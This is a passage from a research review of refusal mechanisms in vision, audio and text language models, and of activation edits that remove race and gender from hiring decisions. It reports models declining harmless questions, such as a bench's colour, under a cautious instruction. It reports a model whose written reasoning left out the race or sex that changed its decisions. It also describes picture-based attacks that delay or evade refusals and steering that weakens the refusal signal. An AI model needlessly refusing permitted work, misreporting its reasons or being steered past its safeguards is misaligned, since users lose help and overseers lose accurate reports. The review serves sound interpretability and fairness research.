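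Speech allows a similar test in which the words stay the same. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, had a synthesizer read harmful requests aloud. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed from text had 99% as much influence on spoken requests as one computed from speech. The direction computed from speech had 73% as much influence on written requests as the one computed from text. The influential directions were in the backbone, not where the audio enters it. A model that internally transcribes speech would produce much the same result, so this shows that spoken words reach the text mechanism but is weaker evidence about sounds that have no written equivalent.

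*SARSteer* (2025) reports that directions computed by contrasting harmful and safe speech were unreliable because the recordings differed in too many other ways, but directions taken from written refusals worked.

### Why pictures often fail to trigger it

If pictures can trigger the refusal mechanism, it is unclear why Molmo2 captioned almost everything. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests in which the text is harmless and only the addition of the picture makes the request dangerous. In their pilot test, a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the words and 53.3% of the time when it was in the picture.

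They read 200 of Qwen3-VL 8B's failures. In 37%, the model seemed to have missed the dangerous object. In the other 63%, it responded to the object without treating it as dangerous. When asked about swapping parts of "this mechanical item", for instance, it identified a firearm and gave advice. So in most of these failures, the model recognised what was in the picture but did not refuse.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the layers involved in refusal give too little attention to dangerous parts of an image. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful image patches received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These shares are hard to compare because a short question contains a handful of words and an image may contain hundreds of patches, so one dangerous word would naturally get a larger share than one dangerous object.

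Their intervention is more informative. They took the average activation for harmful written requests that the model refused, subtracted the average for risky image-text pairs that it answered, and added the resulting direction to the activations for risky pairs. The models became more inclined to refuse, and at some layers the increase was much larger for risky pairs than for harmless ones. After the direction was trained further, unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on a benchmark not used in training. Unlike MARS, this method uses risky images to build the direction, so its results are weaker evidence that a signal learned only from text transfers to images.

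The earlier study *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a difference in timing. It translated the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words and measured how closely those scores matched a set of refusal words such as "sorry" and "unable". Direct harmful questions produced a strong match with or without a corresponding picture. Indirectly worded attacks produced a weaker match that peaked in later layers, and adding a generated picture delayed the peak further. The attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late.

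Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of converting a picture into a form the backbone can use. Since direct questions with pictures showed a strong signal, indirect wording probably matters more than the picture. The signal was still useful for detecting unsafe prompts in LLaVA, with an AUC of 0.997 on one image benchmark and 0.846 on another.

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the general shift caused by a picture gets in the way of refusal. They chose requests that LLaVA 1.5 7B always refused as text. With attack pictures attached, it refused 16% of them, and subtracting the average shift caused by harmless pictures raised that to 62%. A random change of the same size had no effect. These refusals, too, were identified by stock phrases. When a judge model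 assessed the replies from all five models, most of the requests with pictures were already being declined without the subtraction, and the average gain shrank from 41 points to 8.

The evidence that text and images share a refusal mechanism is therefore compatible with the evidence that they differ. The backbone has a mechanism that both can use, which is why text neurons affect refusals of pictures and text directions can distinguish unsafe pictures. Words activate it reliably, but pictures often activate it weakly or late, and the shift any picture causes can hide the signal. A refusal trained in text should then apply to an image when the image brings the model to a similar internal state, as a picture of written words does. In UNLINK-VL, the text training attached refusals to names, and a photograph of Taylor Swift may not have evoked her name strongly enough to trigger them.

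### Refusals to judge people

Models may not refuse questions about people through the same mechanism as harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The directions were related but distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal.

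*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. When the model declined to reveal its system prompt, adding a direction derived from harmful requests raised its use of safety vocabulary from 2.6 to 10.4 words per 100 tokens, but it still declined. This suggests that different kinds of request reach a common refusal step by partly different paths. Requests to judge people could well do the same, though neither study tested them.

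Refusals of image requests may also have a different reason. The image models that Datta and colleagues tested typically cited missing evidence rather than danger, saying that appearance does not reveal sexual orientation. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of refusal using harmless questions that a picture cannot answer. Telling three models to decline when evidence was lacking raised refusals by 19 to 45 points, while telling them to decline harmful requests changed refusals by −2 to +13 points. The second instruction also told the models to answer harmless questions normally, so the contrast may only show that they followed instructions. Suresh and colleagues did find a direction, computed from questions the model naturally refused and answered, that modestly increased such refusals across different prompts. Comparing it with a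 direction computed from harmful requests would help show whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

The pictures also differ. In the experiments on harmful requests, the picture usually contains something dangerous, such as a gun, that could trigger a refusal. An ordinary portrait does not, so any trigger has to come from the wording of the question. A request to shortlist applicants has no sensitive wording either, so it would not trigger even a refusal mechanism that text and images fully shared.

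A refusal direction also doesn't measure what the model has concluded. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions for recognising harm and for refusing differ at some layers, so a model can represent a request as harmful without moving towards a refusal. If questions about people work similarly, finding one refusal mechanism for text and images would help predict which questions a model declines, but it would not show whether the model has judged the person.

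Researchers could use the methods above to test fairly directly whether text and images share a refusal mechanism. They could compute a refusal direction from written questions about people that a model declines and similar ones that it answers, then check whether that direction predicts when the model refuses the same questions about photographs. They could also measure the refusal signal along that direction while the model ranks applicants whose pictures differ only in apparent race or sex. If the ranking changed with the face while the signal stayed low, the model would be judging applicants by apparent race or sex in a task that its refusal training had not reached.

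## What the model still represents while it declines

When a model declines, it may be withholding an answer or may never have formed one. Researchers have looked for a withheld answer by comparing a model's activations when it answers and when it declines, and by changing those activations to see whether the model then answers.

### Declining to name the colour of a bench

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) make the most direct attempt to answer this question. They gave three models 2,000 pictures with questions from each of three benchmarks. VQA-v2 asks open questions about everyday photographs, GQA asks about objects and how they relate to each other, and POPE asks whether a particular object is in the picture. Each model received every question twice with the same image, once with an instruction to answer concisely and once with an instruction to be safe and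 cautious and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible.

The cautious instruction made the models decline many easy questions. When asked the colour of a bench, Phi-3-Vision answered "Brown" under the ordinary instruction but apologized that it couldn't assist under the cautious one. The table shows the percentage of questions each model declined under the ordinary instruction, then under the cautious one.

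| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0 → 32 | 0 → 28 | 0 → 56 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0 → 13 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44 | 4 → 40 | 6 → 36 |

(The paper labels these figures as percentages but prints them as proportions, such as 0.56 for Qwen3-VL on POPE. A later table divides the same replies into 0.41 correct, 0.56 declined and 0.03 wrong, which add up to 1. And if LLaVA's 0.03 on GQA were a percentage, it would be less than one question in 2,000.)

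Some of these replies may not be refusals. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any reply containing certain phrases, including "not visible", as a refusal. Asked whether there was a car in one POPE image, Qwen3-VL replied "No" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one, which is practically the same answer. Qwen3-VL's 56% is therefore probably too high.

### The visual influence score

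To find out whether the models were still using the picture when they declined, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured what changed. Their visual influence score at layer l is

V_l = z_l(clear image) − z_l(blurred image),

where z_l is the score that the layer's activations give to one particular token. That token is always the first one in the model's reply to the clear image. If "Brown" scores 14 with the clear picture and 9 with the blurred one, the visual influence is 5.

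The image still influenced declined replies throughout the network, although according to the paper's captions this influence weakened in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models can still detect the answer while refusing to give it.

The score doesn't establish that the model still represents the answer while it declines. When the model answers, the tracked token is part of the answer, but when it declines, the token is the start of the refusal, such as "Not" in "Not visible". The score then measures how much the picture affects the refusal. A model that couldn't make out the bench could score just as high, because its refusal would also depend on what was in the picture. A better test would track the answer, "Brown", while the model declines and check whether that token's score still depends on the image.

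### What came back when the refusal signal was weaker

The stronger evidence is that weakening the models' internal refusal signal brought answers back while the cautious instruction was still in place. LLaVA had declined few questions to begin with. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply from the other two models before and after the signal was weakened.

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
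|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate fell by 23 percentage points and its rate of correct answers rose by 18. Phi-3-Vision improved even more on POPE, where it also gave fewer wrong answers. Guessing can't explain either result, so the models must still have had much of the information they needed when they declined.

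Qwen3-VL's results on POPE are much less convincing. Its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong ones by 30, about what random guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. Wrong answers make up about half of the new answers here, although Gupta and Chakraborty call their increase modest compared with the fall in refusals. The paper's tables also omit accuracy under the ordinary instruction, which would show whether the model recovered its original answers.

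Even the good results say little about refusal training. The caution came from an instruction, which, unlike training, can't remove anything from the weights.

The questions were also harmless and mostly about perception, such as the colour of a bench. The model can see that colour in the picture, but to guess someone's sexual orientation it has to combine what it perceives with a stereotype. If weakening the refusal signal produced such a guess, the model might have formed it only after the change, so the experiment would show that the model could make the judgment, but not that it had already made it while declining.

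### Controls, and refusals that came from training

Gupta and Chakraborty don't report what happens if they change the activations by the same amount in a random direction. Suresh and colleagues, who studied questions that a picture can't answer, did make that comparison. Pushing activations towards refusal increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1 to 15 percentage points. In two instruction settings, they also tried a random direction and one computed after shuffling the labels that marked which questions the model had refused. The real direction raised refusals by 5 to 12 points more than either control.

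The effect is therefore specific to the direction, although each model had only one control of each kind. Suresh and colleagues note that controlling refusals through this direction doesn't show that refusals normally depend on it. Their experiment also can't reveal a withheld answer, because the pictures don't contain one.

They did find, however, that fine-tuning three models on 10,000 examples raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 14–35% to 88–95%. None of the trained models refused a simple request to describe a picture. Across this and three other training methods, accuracy on a general test with images changed by −2.2 to +0.9 points. Training can thus greatly increase refusals without noticeably harming overall perception, though a general test could easily miss the loss of one particular judgment.

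Some trained models also refused and answered in the same reply. One model did this in up to 31% of its replies after ordinary fine-tuning. One of the replies Datta and colleagues published also does this.

### Probes and information that goes unused

Researchers can also look for an attribute with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations. For a person's gender, the usual form is

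P(woman | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about gender. But the labels teach the probe how to extract that information, and the model itself may never do so.

In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.2 3B correctly identified whether a message was signed with a man's or a woman's name up to 72% of the time, yet the name had no effect on the model's replies. The message's style was easier to read from the activations and did affect the replies. If that model declined to guess a user's gender from a signature, a successful probe wouldn't mean that the refusal was hiding a judgment.

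Internal differences can also be larger than differences in behaviour. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how strongly models' activations represented job applicants as experts, and concluded that tests of behaviour often underestimate these internal differences. The extra difference could be a judgment that would affect behaviour on another task, or information the model never uses.

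*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) trained probes on three speech encoders to read speakers' sex and accent. The probes scored 0.92 to 0.94 for sex, where chance is 0.5, and 0.54 to 0.70 for accent, where chance is about 0.19. So when an audio model can't name a speaker's accent, as in Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues' experiment, its encoder may still represent the accent. A probe can't show whether the accent then affects the model's advice.

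### Female associations and male answers

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested a judgment closer to those that refusals are meant to prevent. They generated pictures of faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations. Asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. When asked "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", they mostly guessed male, even for jobs that women usually do. All four models called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, though the guesses for makeup artists were mostly female.

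The researchers then measured the gender associations of each image's activations. They converted each patch's activation into the form the model uses for words and found the 20 closest entries in a list of male and female terms. The patch's score is the number of female terms minus the number of male terms, divided by 20, so 14 female and 6 male terms give a score of 0.4. For each image, they averaged the strongest 5% of patch scores.

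For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the association was female in the middle layers, then faded or turned male towards the end. Male associations lasted through every layer. As a check, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on pictures of people whose gender was visible, and it was 97% accurate at one layer. On the ambiguous pictures, the probe's results correlated with the new score at 0.52, so the two methods only partly agree.

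Their interventions suggest that the middle-layer association affects the answer. In Qwen2-VL, removing a gender direction at one middle layer reduced "female" guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the drop for librarians, from 50% to 40%, represents two pictures. In another test, adding a direction computed from pictures of women raised "female" guesses for three occupations from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that a strong enough female signal can change the answer, but not that the weaker signal already in the model normally does.

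The florist figure has no gender, so the models can't be hiding knowledge that it is a woman. The score may reflect the flowers or the colours. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female association. The models' neutral descriptions, male guesses and female associations also differ, so it isn't obvious which of them should count as the withheld judgment.

Refusal training also didn't create the pattern, since a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same fading of female associations. When the model received just the name of an occupation in text, the female association grew towards the final layer instead, so the same model handled one stereotype differently in words and pictures.

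### Removing an attribute instead of staying silent about it

The attribute remains in the model's activations when the model refuses. Another way to test whether the model uses the attribute is to neutralize it there and see whether the model's decisions change. If they do, the model was using the attribute, whatever answer it gives when asked.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on hiring decisions based on résumés. In simple tests, where names signalled race and sex, telling the models not to discriminate nearly eliminated differences in interview rates. The differences returned when the prompt included a real company's name, location and culture. Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9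 points. All four models favoured Black candidates, and the gaps between the sexes favoured women.

For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, yet its written reasoning never mentioned either. This is clear evidence that an unstated judgment affected its decisions, although the model wasn't refusing a question.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four models with downloadable weights. For each attribute, they found a direction u that separates the two groups and a midpoint b between the groups' averages along it. They replaced each activation v with

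v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose activations along u average 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so b, the midpoint, is 4. The edit lowers an activation at 7 by 3 and raises one at 1 by 3, so every activation ends up at 4 along u and is otherwise unchanged. The edit applies at every layer and token, for both race and sex.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Route blocking would be expected to produce this pattern, because the directions had carried information that the decisions depended on. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

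The edit also worked when a proxy indicated race. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network from one of two historically Black or two mostly White colleges. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap, even though its directions came from a separate set of invented cases. Deleting the names would have left the colleges as a clue to race, which is the usual weakness of fairness through unawareness. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but that wouldn't explain why a race direction reduced the gap.

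Later studies also found that telling a model to ignore information is an unreliable substitute for removing it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models assessing Japanese résumés continued to favour women after being told to disregard names and gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such instructions with withholding race and gender. The instructions mostly reduced the gaps, but they made the model's answers less similar to those it gave without the information. A model told to ignore race may overcorrect, because it can't necessarily predict what it would have decided without that information.

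### Training can change the judgment itself

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. The direction of these gaps suggests that training changed how models judge applicants.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested the effect of training more directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, comparing ten models before and after training. The applicant profiles stated race, sex and any disability. Training made the advantages of women and Black applicants about five times as large and the penalty for disabled applicants about two and a half times as large. Across all the trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical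 men, and disabled applicants were 6% less likely than others.

This increase came partly from the models learning to do the task. They hardly responded to qualifications before training, which made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, race and sex gained only a little influence, and disability lost some.

Training also changed the models internally. In the final layer of Olmo 3 32B, it shifted the contribution of being Black or female towards hiring, and the contribution of being disabled slightly away from it. So training can change a model's underlying judgment as well as what it states. These models responded to people's identities differently after training, but they didn't become neutral. The training covered much more than refusals, though, so its effects don't show what a narrow refusal to discuss photographs would do.

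### Removing gender from images

An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar removal with pictures in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active for nearly all faces in one group but not in the others, and switched those features off. The model then received a mixture of the original activation and the autoencoder's altered copy.

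The test questions were about traits such as a pictured person's ability to work under pressure. In InternVL2, the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women fell by 40% to 50%. General performance dropped by 4 to 10 points.

It is less clear that removing gender caused the improvement. In a separate test, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to retrieve photographs for neutral descriptions. Their measure of gender imbalance fell from 18.8 to 13.9 when they switched off the gender features, and to 14.1 when they switched off random features instead. Almost all the improvement therefore came from using the autoencoder's copy, which loses some detail. Switching off race features did have an effect of its own, reducing racial imbalance to 55.8, compared with 61.0 for random features. The main results for InternVL2 don't include a comparison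 with random features, so they are weaker evidence than the hiring experiment that a particular attribute was driving the answers.

A successful removal can also be incomplete. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have a programming degree. One activation averages 5 for men with the degree and 0 for men without it, and 8 and 3 for the corresponding women. The overall average is 4 for both sexes:

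0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.

A linear probe for sex, trained on this activation for all the applicants, would find nothing. But among applicants with the degree, women still average 3 points higher than men, and an employer is likely to be choosing between those applicants.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested four image models after applying a standard method that makes the groups' overall averages equal. They found that the attribute could still be detected within task groups. In chest X-rays, for example, a chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They also prove that when an attribute is associated with the task, no method can remove all linear traces of it both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. A test of whether race or sex has been removed from a hiring model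 therefore needs to compare applicants with the same qualifications.
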